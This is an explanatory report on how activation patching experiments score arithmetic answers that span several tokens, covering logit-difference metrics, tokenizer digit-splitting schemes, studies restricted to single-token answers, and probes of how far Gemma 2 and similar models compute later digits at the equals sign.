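# Measuring causal effects on multi-token numerical answers in activation patching

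## Activation patching and how numbers are split into tokens

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given output. The experimenter runs the network on one input, saves some of its internal values, writes them into a second run on a different input, and measures how much the output changes. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a trained network by working out the computation inside it. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis. In arithmetic, it can show which parts of a language model cause it to write 579 after "123+456=".

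Activation patching results depend partly on how the experimenter scores the output. The usual scores apply to a single next token, but many models write 579 as three tokens.

### What the model computes

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, the entries of a fixed vocabulary: words, fragments of words, punctuation marks, digits or groups of digits. For any sequence it makes a next-token prediction, which is a probability for every entry in the vocabulary of coming next. Behind each probability stands a logit, a raw score that can be any real number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that add up to one. If $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$, then

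$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. To write more than one token, the model appends its choice to the sequence and predicts again.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer carries a vector, the residual stream, through a stack of layers at each token position. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, MLP (feed-forward) layers process the vector at their own position, and both add their output to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix to get the logits (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025, *Benford's Curse*). Below, "component" means any part that an experimenter can patch: an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron, or the residual stream at one layer and position.

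### One patching experiment, step by step

For example, an experimenter might use "123+456=" as the base prompt, whose run they alter, and "123+562=" as the source prompt, which supplies the activations. An activation is the value a component outputs during a run.

1. Run the source prompt and store the activations. A model that can add predicts 685.
2. Run the base prompt untouched and record its output, 579.
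3. Run the base prompt again, and when the computation reaches the chosen component (say, the MLP layer in layer 20 at the "=" sign) overwrite its activation with the stored one. All later layers compute from the altered value.
4. Compare the output of this patched run with the outputs of the two unpatched runs.
5. Repeat for every other component of interest.

Papers use different names for the two prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, copy activations from a "clean" prompt into a "corrupted" one. *PatchLens* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, uses "source" and "target". The term "base" comes from work on interchange interventions, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of Llama, uses "source" and "base" as this report does.

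Some experimenters make the corrupted prompt by adding random noise to the model's input vectors. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens instead where possible, because they found signs that noise breaks the mechanisms under study. Noise also leaves the corrupted prompt without a definite answer. Using a pair of sums avoids both problems, but the two prompts must have the same number of tokens so that their positions correspond.

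*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) patches the output of one layer's attention at the last position from a source prompt into a base prompt and measures the probabilities of both prompts' answers. The base prompt is "Please calculate 78 + 62 =", and the source prompt changes one operand ("78 + 93") or the operator ("78 - 62"). When the operator differed, patching layer 14 lowered the probability of the correct base answer by more than 30%.

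Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a patch traces only the difference between the two prompts. Copying activations from "123+562=" into "123+456=" can expose components that handle the second operand or the sum, but not a component that only detects that the answer should be a number, because that component does the same thing in both runs.

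A patch that brings in the source behaviour shows that the activation was sufficient to produce it, while a patch that destroys the base behaviour shows that the original activation was necessary to maintain it. These claims are easy to confuse. With two valid sums, a single patch gives evidence about both, and it can support one without the other. For example, if the model writes 685 only when two components both carry the new operand, patching either one alone may spoil 579 without producing 685.

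### Three ways to score one token

Suppose for now that each answer is a single token. Let $r$ be the token of the source answer, 685, and $b$ that of the base answer, 579. The standard measures are the probability $p(r)$, the log-probability $\log p(r)$, and the logit difference $z_r - z_b$. The effect of a patch is the measure's value in the patched run minus its value in the unpatched base run. The logit difference equals $\log p(r) - \log p(b)$, because the softmax denominator is the same for both tokens and cancels.

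The three respond quite differently to the same push. If a patch raises $z_r$ by a small amount and leaves the other logits alone, the probability rises by $p(1-p)$ times that amount, the log-probability by $(1-p)$ times, and the logit difference by exactly that amount. For a push of 2 logits the figures are these:

| Probability of 685 before | Probability after | Change in log-probability | Change in logit difference |
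|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.007 | +1.99 | +2 |
| 0.27 | 0.73 | +1.00 | +2 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | +0.01 | +2 |

Probability therefore exaggerates effects near the threshold where one answer overtakes another and understates effects elsewhere. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives the example of a 2-logit increase, which can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the model started. A component can look decisive only because other components had already brought the answer close to the threshold.

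The distortion changes results in practice. Zhang and Nanda patched five MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL while it completed factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". The summed effect at the last token of the subject was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

Another problem with probability is that it cannot fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda show this on a task where GPT-2 small must complete "John gave a book to" with the right one of two names. Earlier work had found that attention head 11.10 works against the right name. In the corrupted run, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, short of the detection threshold of about −0.027, so it was not detected using probability, although it was using logit difference.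 The same problem arises in arithmetic. A model that can add gives 685 almost no probability after "123+456=", so patching a component that opposes 685 can barely lower that probability further.

Log-probability does better when the answer's probability is low, but it saturates when that probability is high, as the last row of the table shows. Raising the answer's logit further then barely changes its log-probability. The metric is also unspecific, because a component that raises the logits of all three-digit numbers will raise the log-probability of 685, even though it has nothing to do with this particular sum.

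The logit difference avoids both problems because components add their outputs to the residual stream, and logits are a linear function of that stream apart from the normalisation. A component that always adds one logit in favour of 685 over 579 therefore raises the difference by one, whatever the other components have done. Effects are roughly additive, though later components react to earlier ones, and anything that raises both answers' logits equally cancels out. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure most when measures disagree, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes its normalised form as standard practice.

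The weakness of the logit difference is that it compares only two tokens. If the patched model's top prediction is now 585, a blend of the two sums, the logit difference between 685 and 579 does not show this. The difference can also rise when a patch simply damages the model. In the base run, 579 has a much higher logit than 685. Damage flattens the model's output distribution, so 579 loses more than 685 and the difference rises, even though the patch has carried over no information about 685. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the individual logits or log-probabilities.

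To compare components across prompts, experimenters usually rescale. If $m$ is the chosen measure, always computed for the same tokens, the normalised effect is

$$E = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{base}}}{m_{\text{source}} - m_{\text{base}}}$$

with $m_{\text{base}}$ and $m_{\text{source}}$ taken from the unpatched runs. A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means full transfer: the patched run scores as the source run does. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), which uses this formula, adds that a negative value is a move away from the source. Values above 1 are possible too. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of number comparison, says outright that its version need not lie between 0 and 1.

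The normalised effect is unstable when the unpatched runs score nearly alike, since, as *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) warns, dividing a tiny change by a tiny denominator gives an enormous percentage. Intermediate values are also ambiguous, because an effect of 0.5 could mean that the patch transferred half the information or none of it. If the logit difference is −10 in the base run and +10 in the source run, a patch that damages the model so badly that it no longer distinguishes the two answers brings the difference to 0 and the normalised effect to 0.5.

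### How a number becomes tokens

So far we have assumed that 685 is one token. Whether it is depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into vocabulary entries before the model reads it.

Older tokenizers split numbers inconsistently. Byte pair encoding, the usual method, builds a vocabulary by merging strings that often occur together, and frequency has little to do with place value. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) gives the example of a vocabulary with a token for 710 but not for 711. According to *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* (2024), the tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3 split 2249 into 2 and 249, 2250 into 22 and 50, and 2251 into 225 and 1.

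Most newer models follow one of two consistent schemes. Digit-level tokenisation makes each digit its own token, so generating 578 takes three steps. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) lists Gemma 2 as using this scheme, *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports the same for Qwen 2.5, and *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) finds that Qwen3 mostly does too. Multi-digit tokenisation makes each number up to a limit, usually 999, a single token. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 use this scheme, and *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's recent open-weight models do as well. The number 100 is therefore one token in Llama 3 but three in Gemma and Qwen, as *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) shows in a table.

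Commercial models also differ in whether they split numbers into single-digit or multi-digit tokens. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) classify GPT-4o and GPT-5 as using multi-digit tokens and find strong evidence that Gemini 2.5 uses one token per digit. The evidence for Claude is indirect because Anthropic's interface returns token counts but not where the tokens split. *Watermark Claims Under Test* measured token counts for increasingly long digit strings on two Claude models in September 2026. The count rose at the 1st, 4th, 7th and every third digit after that, which is consistent with grouping digits in threes from the start of the number.

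Whether a tokenizer groups digits from the left or the right matters once a number has four digits. The Llama 3 splitting rule, given on PyTorch's *TikTokenTokenizer* page, matches runs of one to three digits from left to right, so it splits 2164 into 216 and 4. Tests in *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* found the same split for Llama 3 and GPT-4, while Gemma split the number into 2, 1, 6 and 4. People group digits from the right, as in 2,164. *TokEval* (2026) includes a right-aligned rule for comparison, which splits 1234567 into 1, 234 and 567.

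The first token of an answer therefore has no fixed place value in Llama 3. The token 216 stands for 216 in a three-digit answer and for 2160 in a four-digit one. Multi-digit models also have the problem of multi-token answers, but only from 1000 upward. For example, 2164 and 2169 share their first token, just as 578 and 562 do in Gemma.

A tokenizer's splitting rule alone does not establish how it splits numbers. *TokEval* reports a tokenizer whose rule allowed groups of three digits but whose vocabulary contained only the ten single digits. It is safer to tokenise the actual answers and inspect the resulting tokens.

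### The two example pairs

Two pairs of prompts will serve from here on.

| Pair | Base prompt and answer | Source prompt and answer | Answer tokens, digit-level | Answer tokens, multi-digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main pair | 123+456=579 | 123+562=685 | 5, 7, 9 and 6, 8, 5 | 579 and 685 |
| Shared-first-digit pair | 347+231=578 | 347+215=562 | 5, 7, 8 and 5, 6, 2 | 578 and 562 |

In Llama 3, the measures above work for both pairs without changes, because each answer is a single token and the two tokens in each pair differ. Many arithmetic studies cover only this case. For example, *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) decodes a single token after each patch.

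In Gemma 2 or Qwen 2.5, the main pair can still be scored at the first token, where the choice is between 6 and 5. But that score reflects only the hundreds digit, so a patch that turned 579 into 679 would look as successful as one that turned it into 685.

The shared-first-digit pair is worse. Each answer has three tokens, and the first is 5 in both, so the logit difference at that position is the logit of 5 minus itself, which is zero in every run. The normalised effect is then zero divided by zero, and even a patch that transferred all of 562 would not change the logit difference. The answers differ only in their second and third tokens, which the model predicts after the earlier digits are in place. The experimenter must either supply those digits (teacher forcing) or let the model generate them. The source sum also has a carry from the units to the tens (7+5=12) that the base sum lacks,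 so a patch may move the carry as well as the digits.

The published example above, 78+62 against 78+93, would be such a pair in a model that tokenizes each digit separately, because the answers, 140 and 171, both begin with 1. A correct first token is also weak evidence that the rest of the number is correct. Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 additions whose answers had more digits than either operand. The model got the first three digits, which make up its first output token, right essentially every time, but it got the whole sum right in only 8.25% of cases.

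## Why most arithmetic studies allow only single-token answers

The simplest way to deal with multi-token answers is to avoid them. Most researchers who patch activations in arithmetic choose a model that writes small numbers as single tokens, then keep only the problems whose answers fit in one token. This limits which models they can study, and their results may not hold for other models.

### How the practice began

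Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that produce its answers to questions such as "How much is 11 plus 7?" Their main model was the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They wrote six question templates for each of the four arithmetic operators and made 50 pairs of prompts from each template, 1,200 pairs in all. For each pair, they copied the output of one MLP or attention layer at one token position from the source prompt into the base prompt. They then measured the relative change in the probabilities of the two answers.

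This measure requires each answer to have its own entry in the vocabulary. Stolfo and colleagues therefore limited operands and results to the range 1 to 300, because GPT-J's tokenizer splits larger numbers. When they wrote numbers as words, they stopped at "twenty" for the same reason. They also tested LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic. LLaMA's tokenizer makes every digit a separate token, which they said made it "problematic" to compare the probabilities of multi-digit numbers, so they allowed only single-digit results for these models.

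In GPT-J, patching had large effects in the first MLP layer at the operands, in the middle attention layers at the last token of the prompt, and in the MLPs around layer 20 at that last token. The effect at the operands is unsurprising because the two prompts differ there. The other two effects could reflect information about either the operands or the result. To distinguish these possibilities, Stolfo and colleagues used pairs of prompts with different operands but the same result, such as 25+7 and 14+18. Patching a component that carries only the result should have little effect between such prompts.

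The late MLPs lost most of their effect in this test, while the same attention layers still had the largest effects. The table gives the share of the total MLP effect (on a logarithmic scale) that came from the later half of the layers at the last token.

| Model | Results allowed | Share when results differ | Share when results are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 1 to 300 | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1 to 300 | 43.2% | 5.8% |
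| LLaMA 7B | single digits | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Goat | single digits | 33.5% | 7.4% |
| GPT-J, numbers as words | "one" to "twenty" | 27.8% | 4.5% |

Stolfo and colleagues concluded that attention brings the operands and operator to the last token, where late MLPs turn them into the result. Two further checks support this. The share was only 8.7% when GPT-J had to repeat a number from the prompt, so these MLPs do not simply handle any numerical answer. When they fine-tuned Pythia on three-operand problems, its accuracy rose from 0.9% to 39.7% and the share rose from 13.5% to 24.7%. Using log-probabilities instead of probabilities also highlighted the same sites in GPT-J.

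### Later studies kept the restriction

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis to single neurons in Llama 3, Pythia and GPT-J, using only prompts in which both operands and the result were single tokens. Patching again pointed to middle and late MLPs at the last position. They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a value from an activation. In Llama 3 8B, a probe with 1,000 possible answers did well only at the last position, from layer 16 onward. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic.

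Many of these neurons follow simple rules. For example, one is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the tokens in that range. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 have no single tokens for these numbers, so at least this part of the mechanism cannot carry over to them unchanged. The nearest equivalent would be to raise the logit of 1 at the first step and the logits of 5, 6, 7 and 8 at the second.

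In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested how little of the network is enough for "mental math", which they define as problems that a model can solve with a one-token response. In the first 15 of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers, they blocked tokens from exchanging information about the particular problem. They then let the last token receive information from the others in only two layers, and blocked it again in the rest. This reduced model correctly solved 99.5% of the sums of three numbers that the full model got right.

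Mamidanna and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their analysis is that it depends on a "cooperative" tokenizer, one that gives each number its own token. They leave Qwen and Gemma to future work because their methods cannot yet handle numbers that span several tokens.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) also required single-token answers for arithmetic in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, which studies whether a model uses the same circuit, or set of connected components, for different versions of a task. They ran arithmetic only on Llama 3.1 because the tokenizers of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 split most two- and three-digit numbers. They explain that single-token answers keep "multi-token decoding behavior" from confounding the circuit. As a result, arithmetic supplied only 5 of their 136 comparisons between versions of a task.

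Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, chose three Llama 3 models to avoid the "complications" of multi-token numbers. This limited their data, since only 2,520 multiplication problems had single-token answers. They found neurons that the models use for symbolic sums, word problems and Python code alike. When Llama 3 8B solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful format to the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. They draw a conclusion about arithmetic in language models generally, and they list testing only Llama models as a limitation, but not testing only single-token answers.

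Some studies are partial exceptions. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) computes its scores over all the answer's tokens but examines MLP units only at the last position of the prompt. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examines a later position, the fifth digit that Qwen3 generates.

### The argument for single-token answers

The reasoning for allowing only single-token answers has four steps. Researchers rarely state the last one, but they need it to draw any conclusion about language models in general.

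1. A model produces a single-token answer in one forward pass, a single run from input to prediction. Everything that determines the answer happens in that run.
2. The run ends in one probability distribution with an entry for every candidate answer, so the experimenter can compare 685 and 579 directly.
3. The model has not yet written any of the answer, so a patch cannot work by changing an early digit that the model then reads back.
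4. Models that write numbers digit by digit compute them in the same way.

The claim about the single forward pass is correct, and the claim about the distribution is very nearly correct. In Llama 3, the token 685 is also the first token of 6850, so its probability includes the probability of some longer numbers, but a model that can add assigns very little probability to those after "123+562=".

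Decoding an answer over several tokens also makes a patch's effects harder to interpret. Suppose a patch changes the first digit that Gemma 2 generates after "123+456=" from 5 to 6, and the second digit then changes from 7 to 8. The patch may have changed the second digit directly, or the new first digit may have changed the model's prediction for the second. Allowing only single-token answers avoids this ambiguity, but it excludes the models in which the ambiguity arises. Generating one digit after another may be part of how Gemma 2 adds, and if so, it is part of what the researcher wants to explain.

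That leaves the assumption that the mechanism carries over. Stolfo and colleagues' results for LLaMA and Goat support it, because both models use digit-level tokenisation and both showed the same late MLP effect at the last token. But the test was narrow. It covered only sums of two positive whole numbers with single-digit answers, which involve no carrying and have no later digits. The results suggest that late MLPs at the last token help produce the first digit, but they do not show where the models compute later digits.

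### Evidence that the output format changes the computation

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, give the main reason to doubt that the mechanism carries over. Their argument starts from training, where a model receives an error signal, the loss, for each next-token prediction. For 347+231=578, a model with multi-digit tokenisation must predict 578 at the "=" sign, so the loss depends on all three digits at once. A digit-level model has to predict only the 5 at that point. It predicts the 7 and the 8 later, with the earlier digits as input and a separate loss for each.

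A random guess at the whole answer has a one in 1,000 chance of being correct in both cases, but the two models' learning problems differ. If the multi-digit model predicts 576, the loss does not reflect that two digits were correct or which one was wrong.

Baeumel and colleagues derive from this the minimal computation hypothesis, that a model computes what its next output token requires and training puts no direct pressure on it to compute more. At the "=" sign, a digit-level model should therefore have computed only the first digit of the answer, and a whole-number model all three digits. Mamidanna and colleagues found that models do their arithmetic at the last token, and suggest a related explanation, that training rewards each next-token prediction. If that is right, the amount of arithmetic done there should depend on how much of the answer the next token contains.

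#### Separating input from output

Experiments on existing language models cannot show whether the output format is responsible, because these models use the same tokenizer for input and output. Baeumel and colleagues therefore trained small transformers, with 4 layers and about 3.4 million parameters each, from scratch on addition problems with results up to 999. The vocabulary had a token for every integer from 0 to 999, so they could choose separately whether the operands and the answer appeared as whole numbers or as digits. They trained 720 models, covering all four combinations with ten random seeds and a range of training settings.

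They also wrote every number with the units first (little-endian order), so that 347+231=578 became 743+132=875. Addition starts from the units, so in this order the model never needs a digit it has not yet reached. This order gives the cleanest test of the hypothesis, but language models do not normally write numbers this way.

With the best training settings, models that wrote digits learned quickly and reliably, whether they read digits or whole numbers. Models that wrote whole numbers learned less reliably. Baeumel and colleagues trained linear probes to read each digit of the answer from the residual stream at the "=" sign, to see what the models had computed by that point. They used the five most accurate checkpoints (saved versions of the models) for each combination of input and output format.

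| Operands | Answer | Sums fully correct | Answer digits the probes could read at "=" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100% | First digit written (units) |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6% | First digit written (units) |
| Digits | Whole number | 98.9% | All three |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 85.3% | All three, the units less clearly |

The probe results differ by output format, as the hypothesis predicts. In the last layer of the models that wrote digits, the probes predicted the second digit with 11% or 12% accuracy, where chance is 10%, and the third digit with 10% or 18%.

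The accuracies give no sign that the output format matters more than the input format. Compared with using digits throughout, changing only the answer to whole numbers lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, changing only the operands lowered it by 1.4, and changing both lowered it by 14.7. These figures come from the best checkpoints, so they don't reflect how unreliable the training was. The claim that the output format drives performance is based on the training curves.

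Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that a probe's failure to read a digit does not prove that the information is absent. A more flexible, non-linear probe did predict the later digits with above-chance accuracy in the middle layers of the models that read whole numbers and wrote digits. They think this probe was doing part of the addition itself, since the signal was gone by the last layer. Probes also cannot show whether a model uses the information they detect, which would take an intervention such as patching.

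#### Writing the hundreds first

In the normal order, the first digit can depend on later ones. For 347+281=628, a model has to work out that 4+8 produces a carry before it can write the 6. For 347+255=602, the carry starts in the units and passes through the tens. The loss at the "=" sign still covers only the first digit, but the model has to do some work on the others to get that digit right.

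Baeumel and colleagues repeated the experiment in this order. The table below shows the accuracy of linear probes in the last layer at the "=" sign. All the models in it wrote their answers as digits, and those selected for the hundreds-first test got every held-out sum right.

| Operands | Second digit, units first | Second digit, hundreds first | Third digit, units first | Third digit, hundreds first |
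|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 11% | 29% | 10% | 13% |
| Whole numbers | 12% | 69% | 18% | 56% |

The models partly computed later digits ahead of time. Baeumel and colleagues attribute this to carrying, which makes the hundreds depend on the tens. The second digit is easier to read than the third because it affects the first digit more often.

This result weakens the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which a digit-level model computes only the next digit. It also shows that the input format matters, because the second digit was readable 29% of the time in one row and 69% in the other, even though both rows have the same output format.

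Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 read and write numbers one digit at a time, hundreds first, so the top row matches them most closely. The small models in that row added perfectly, yet a probe could barely read the units digit at the "=" sign. If Gemma 2 works the same way, copying a late activation at that position from "123+562=" into "123+456=" could transfer the 6 of 685 but little of the 8 and the 5. The model would compute those digits at later positions, using the base prompt's operands. In Llama 3, the same patch could transfer the whole answer.

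#### Large models and published comparisons

It is uncertain whether large models behave like these small ones. Baeumel and colleagues tested only three-digit addition and say that they cannot predict the size of the effect in practice. They cite their earlier paper, *Modular Arithmetic*, as indirect evidence. They summarise it as finding three separate circuits, for hundreds, tens and units, in models with multi-digit tokenisation, and only one in models with digit-level tokenisation. Those models differ in how they read numbers as well as how they write them, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the output format.

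Researchers seldom report what a reader would need to judge this. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from four leading computational linguistics conferences and their companion volumes in 2024 and 2025. Only 11 mentioned how the models they tested split numbers. Of the other 109, 83 compared models that split numbers differently without pointing out the difference, 20 used only models that split them the same way, and 6 used models whose tokenizers the survey could not determine. In the 83 mixed comparisons, part of the gap between two models may come from the different tasks they were trained on rather than from their ability to reason, and this effect could be negligible or decisive in any given paper.

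The survey covers numerical reasoning in general, so it does not show how many patching studies restrict answers to a single token. Of the 11 papers that mentioned tokenisation, though, four covered only one kind of model and described this as a methodological choice.

### What a single-token study can claim

A well-run patching study with single-token answers supports a causal claim about the model it tested. For example, it can show that certain MLPs at the last position of the prompt help Llama 3 produce sums below 1,000. The small transformers do not count against such a claim. The hypothesis predicts that a model with multi-digit tokenisation will compute the whole answer at that position.

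The claim does not automatically extend to larger numbers, even in the same model. Llama 3 writes the answer to 1027+1137 as two tokens, 216 and then 4. It needs the carry from 7+7 to get the first token right, but it does not have to produce the 4 until the next step. A digit-level model is in the same situation with three-digit sums.

A single-token study also can't establish that language models in general do their arithmetic at the last token. For a single-token answer, "the last token" means the last token of the prompt. When a digit-level model writes 685, it predicts a digit at each of three successive last tokens: "=", 6 and 8. Late MLPs might do the arithmetic at all three positions, or the model might prepare some of the later digits at the "=" sign. To find out, a researcher has to patch digit-level models at each position and use a score that registers changes in the later digits.

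## Scoring only the first token of the answer

The simplest way to run a patching experiment on a model that writes numbers in several tokens is to score the first token and ignore the rest. Let the source answer consist of the tokens $r_1, r_2, \dots$ and the base answer of $b_1, b_2, \dots$. The first-token logit difference is

$$D_1 = z_{r_1} - z_{b_1}$$

with both logits taken at the last token of the prompt. For the main pair in Gemma 2, this is the logit of 6 minus the logit of 5 after "123+456=".

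The model computes these two logits before it has written any digit, so nothing a component does at a later position can affect $D_1$. For example, patching an MLP layer at the 6 of 685, where the model predicts the 8, has an effect of exactly zero on $D_1$, however much the 8 depends on that layer. Patching the same layer at the "=" sign can still have a large effect. $D_1$ therefore measures effects only at positions in the prompt, and even there it misses a good deal of the arithmetic.

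### Answers that begin with the same token

$D_1$ is zero in every run when both answers begin with the same token, as 578 and 562 do in Gemma 2. It therefore misses damage as well as success. If a patch harms the model so badly that the logit of 5 falls from 18 to 9, $D_1$ goes from 18 − 18 to 9 − 9, which is still zero.

Such collisions are common. A random three-digit number is equally likely to start with any digit from 1 to 9, so two of them share their first digit one time in nine. Sums collide more often, because large sums are more common than small ones (there are many more ways to reach 950 than 250). Counting all the combinations gives these rates:

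| Two answers drawn at random from | Share with the same first digit |
|---|---|
| All three-digit numbers | 11% |
| Sums of two three-digit numbers, answers up to 999 | 17% |
| Sums of two three-digit numbers, any answer | 39% |

The last figure is so high because 60% of those sums are 1000 or more, and they all start with 1.

Colliding pairs add zeros to an average of raw effects. This shrinks every component's score in the same proportion but doesn't change the ranking of components. Normalising each pair separately is worse, because for colliding pairs it means dividing zero by zero.

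Multi-digit tokenisation makes it rare for two answers to share a first token by chance. In Llama 3, two random four-digit answers do so only one time in 900. But an experimenter who wants to isolate the units digit will choose answers that differ only in that digit, such as 2164 and 2169, and these always share their first token.

A related problem arises when one answer is the beginning of the other. In Llama 3, "34\*17=" and "123\*47=" have the same number of tokens, and their answers are 578 and 5781. The model writes 578 as one token and 5781 as 578 followed by 1, so the answers differ only in whether the model stops after the first token. To score this pair, the experimenter has to compare the logit of 1 at the next step with the logit of whatever token ends the number. That token could be a space, a full stop or a line break, so it helps to fix the ending by including a worked example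 in the prompt.

### How little the first digit depends on the last

When the first tokens do differ, $D_1$ registers work on the lower digits only if that work changes the first digit, which requires a carry. Take two three-digit operands with digits $x_2x_1x_0$ and $y_2y_1y_0$ and a three-digit sum. The first digit of the answer is $x_2 + y_2 + c_2$, where $c_2$ is the carry from the tens:

$$c_2 = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x_1 + y_1 \le 8 \\ c_1 & \text{if } x_1 + y_1 = 9 \\ 1 & \text{if } x_1 + y_1 \ge 10 \end{cases}$$

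Here $c_1$ is the carry from the units. The units digits affect the first digit of the answer only when the tens digits sum to 9. This happens in 10% of random additions, because 10 of the 100 possible pairs of tens digits sum to 9 (0+9, 1+8 and so on up to 9+0). In 347+231 the tens digits sum to 7, so no choice of units digits could change the 5 in 578.

Even in that 10%, replacing the units digits often leaves the carry unchanged. Two random digits sum to 10 or more 45% of the time, so replacing both units digits changes $c_1$ with probability 2 × 0.45 × 0.55, or 49.5%. The first digit of the answer therefore changes in about 5% of sums, compared with about 50% when both tens digits are replaced. In longer sums, the 5% is divided by ten again for each place further right the replaced digits are.

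With more operands, the lower digits affect the first digit of the answer more often, because the carries can be larger. The units can affect the first digit in 20% of sums of three numbers and 30% of sums of four. An experimenter can also choose two-operand sums in which the units determine the first digit. For example, 347+251=598 and 347+255=602 differ in a single units digit, but their answers start with 5 and 6.

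The calculation matters for interpreting published circuits. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, used a next-token metric to estimate how much each connection between components contributes to addition in Gemma 2 2B. The operands had one to eight digits, and Sun found a circuit for each of the 64 combinations of lengths. Grouping the circuits by similarity gave roughly five families: operands of equal length, operands one digit apart, a longer first operand, a longer second operand, and a single-digit second operand. Sun takes the split between a longer first and a longer second operand as a sign that the model does not respect commutativity, the rule that $a+b=b+a$.

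A simpler explanation is that the families reflect different ways of getting the first digit, which they match well. If one operand is at least two digits longer than the other, the first digit of the answer is the first digit of the longer operand in at least about 95% of sums. If it is one digit longer, a carry changes that digit about half the time. If the lengths are equal, the model has to add two leading digits. Even a model that added perfectly would have to copy the digit from a different place when the longer operand came second. Sun's accuracy figures are better evidence on commutativity because they are based on the whole answer. In some cases, swapping the lengths of the operands changed accuracy by more than 20%.

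### What Gemma 2 has computed at the equals sign

How much a first-token measure misses depends on how much of the later digits the model has worked out by the "=" sign. *Modular Arithmetic* tests this in Gemma 2 9B by searching for MLP neurons that respond to one digit position, using a statistic called the Fisher score. A neuron scores highly for the units position if its activation is similar whenever the units digits are the same (7+1, say) and different when they are not.

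From layer 28, where the operands had reached the last position, to the final layer, 70% to 90% of the MLP neurons in each layer responded to the hundreds digits. Many neurons responded to the tens digits in layers 28 to 31, but far fewer did after that. No neurons passed the threshold for the units digits. Copying the hundreds neurons' activations from a source prompt raised the probability of the source's first digit by 87 to 92 percentage points. The paper calls this result "somewhat trivial" because the intervention replaces the activations of most MLP neurons in those layers.

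The minimal computation hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the choice of prompts also partly explains it. None of the sums had a carry, so a neuron that fires when the units digits add up to 10 or more would never have fired, and the search could not have found it. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether Gemma 2 checks the units for a carry. A neuron that represents the units digit of the answer would still have varied between prompts, so not finding one is decent evidence that the model does not compute the final 8 of 578 at the "=" sign.

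### One digit of lookahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, tested sums with carries. They trained linear probes on the residual stream at the "=" sign to predict each digit of a three-digit answer. In Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, which both write one digit at a time, the probes predicted the hundreds digit with high accuracy. Accuracy for the units digit was below 24% in every layer, compared with 10% for random guessing, and accuracy for the tens digit fell in between. In Llama 3, which has to write all three digits at once, the probes could predict them all.

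Baeumel and colleagues propose that the models look exactly one digit ahead. To write the hundreds digit, a model checks whether the tens digits produce a carry, and it guesses when they sum to 9. They calculate that this strategy would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, but this treats the 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. With random digits, 9 is the most common sum, and the prediction is 95%.

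Without a worked example in the prompt, Gemma 2 2B got the first digit right in 92.2% of sums, Mistral in 94.0% and Gemma 2 9B in 98.8%. Gemma 2 9B's score is too high for pure guessing, because even if all its mistakes fell on sums whose tens digits add up to 9, it would still get nearly nine in ten of those right.

A more precise test groups the sums by how they carry. In the first version of the paper, Baeumel and colleagues gave three models 100 sums of each kind. The Gemma model was the older Gemma 7B. The figures are for the first digit of the answer.

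| Kind of sum | Example | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231+124=355 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Units carry, which stops at the tens | 236+125=361 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens carry | 252+163=415 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens sum to 9, units carry | 246+155=401 | 77% | 81% | 100% |
| Tens sum to 9, no carry | 256+142=398 | 71% | 86% | 100% |

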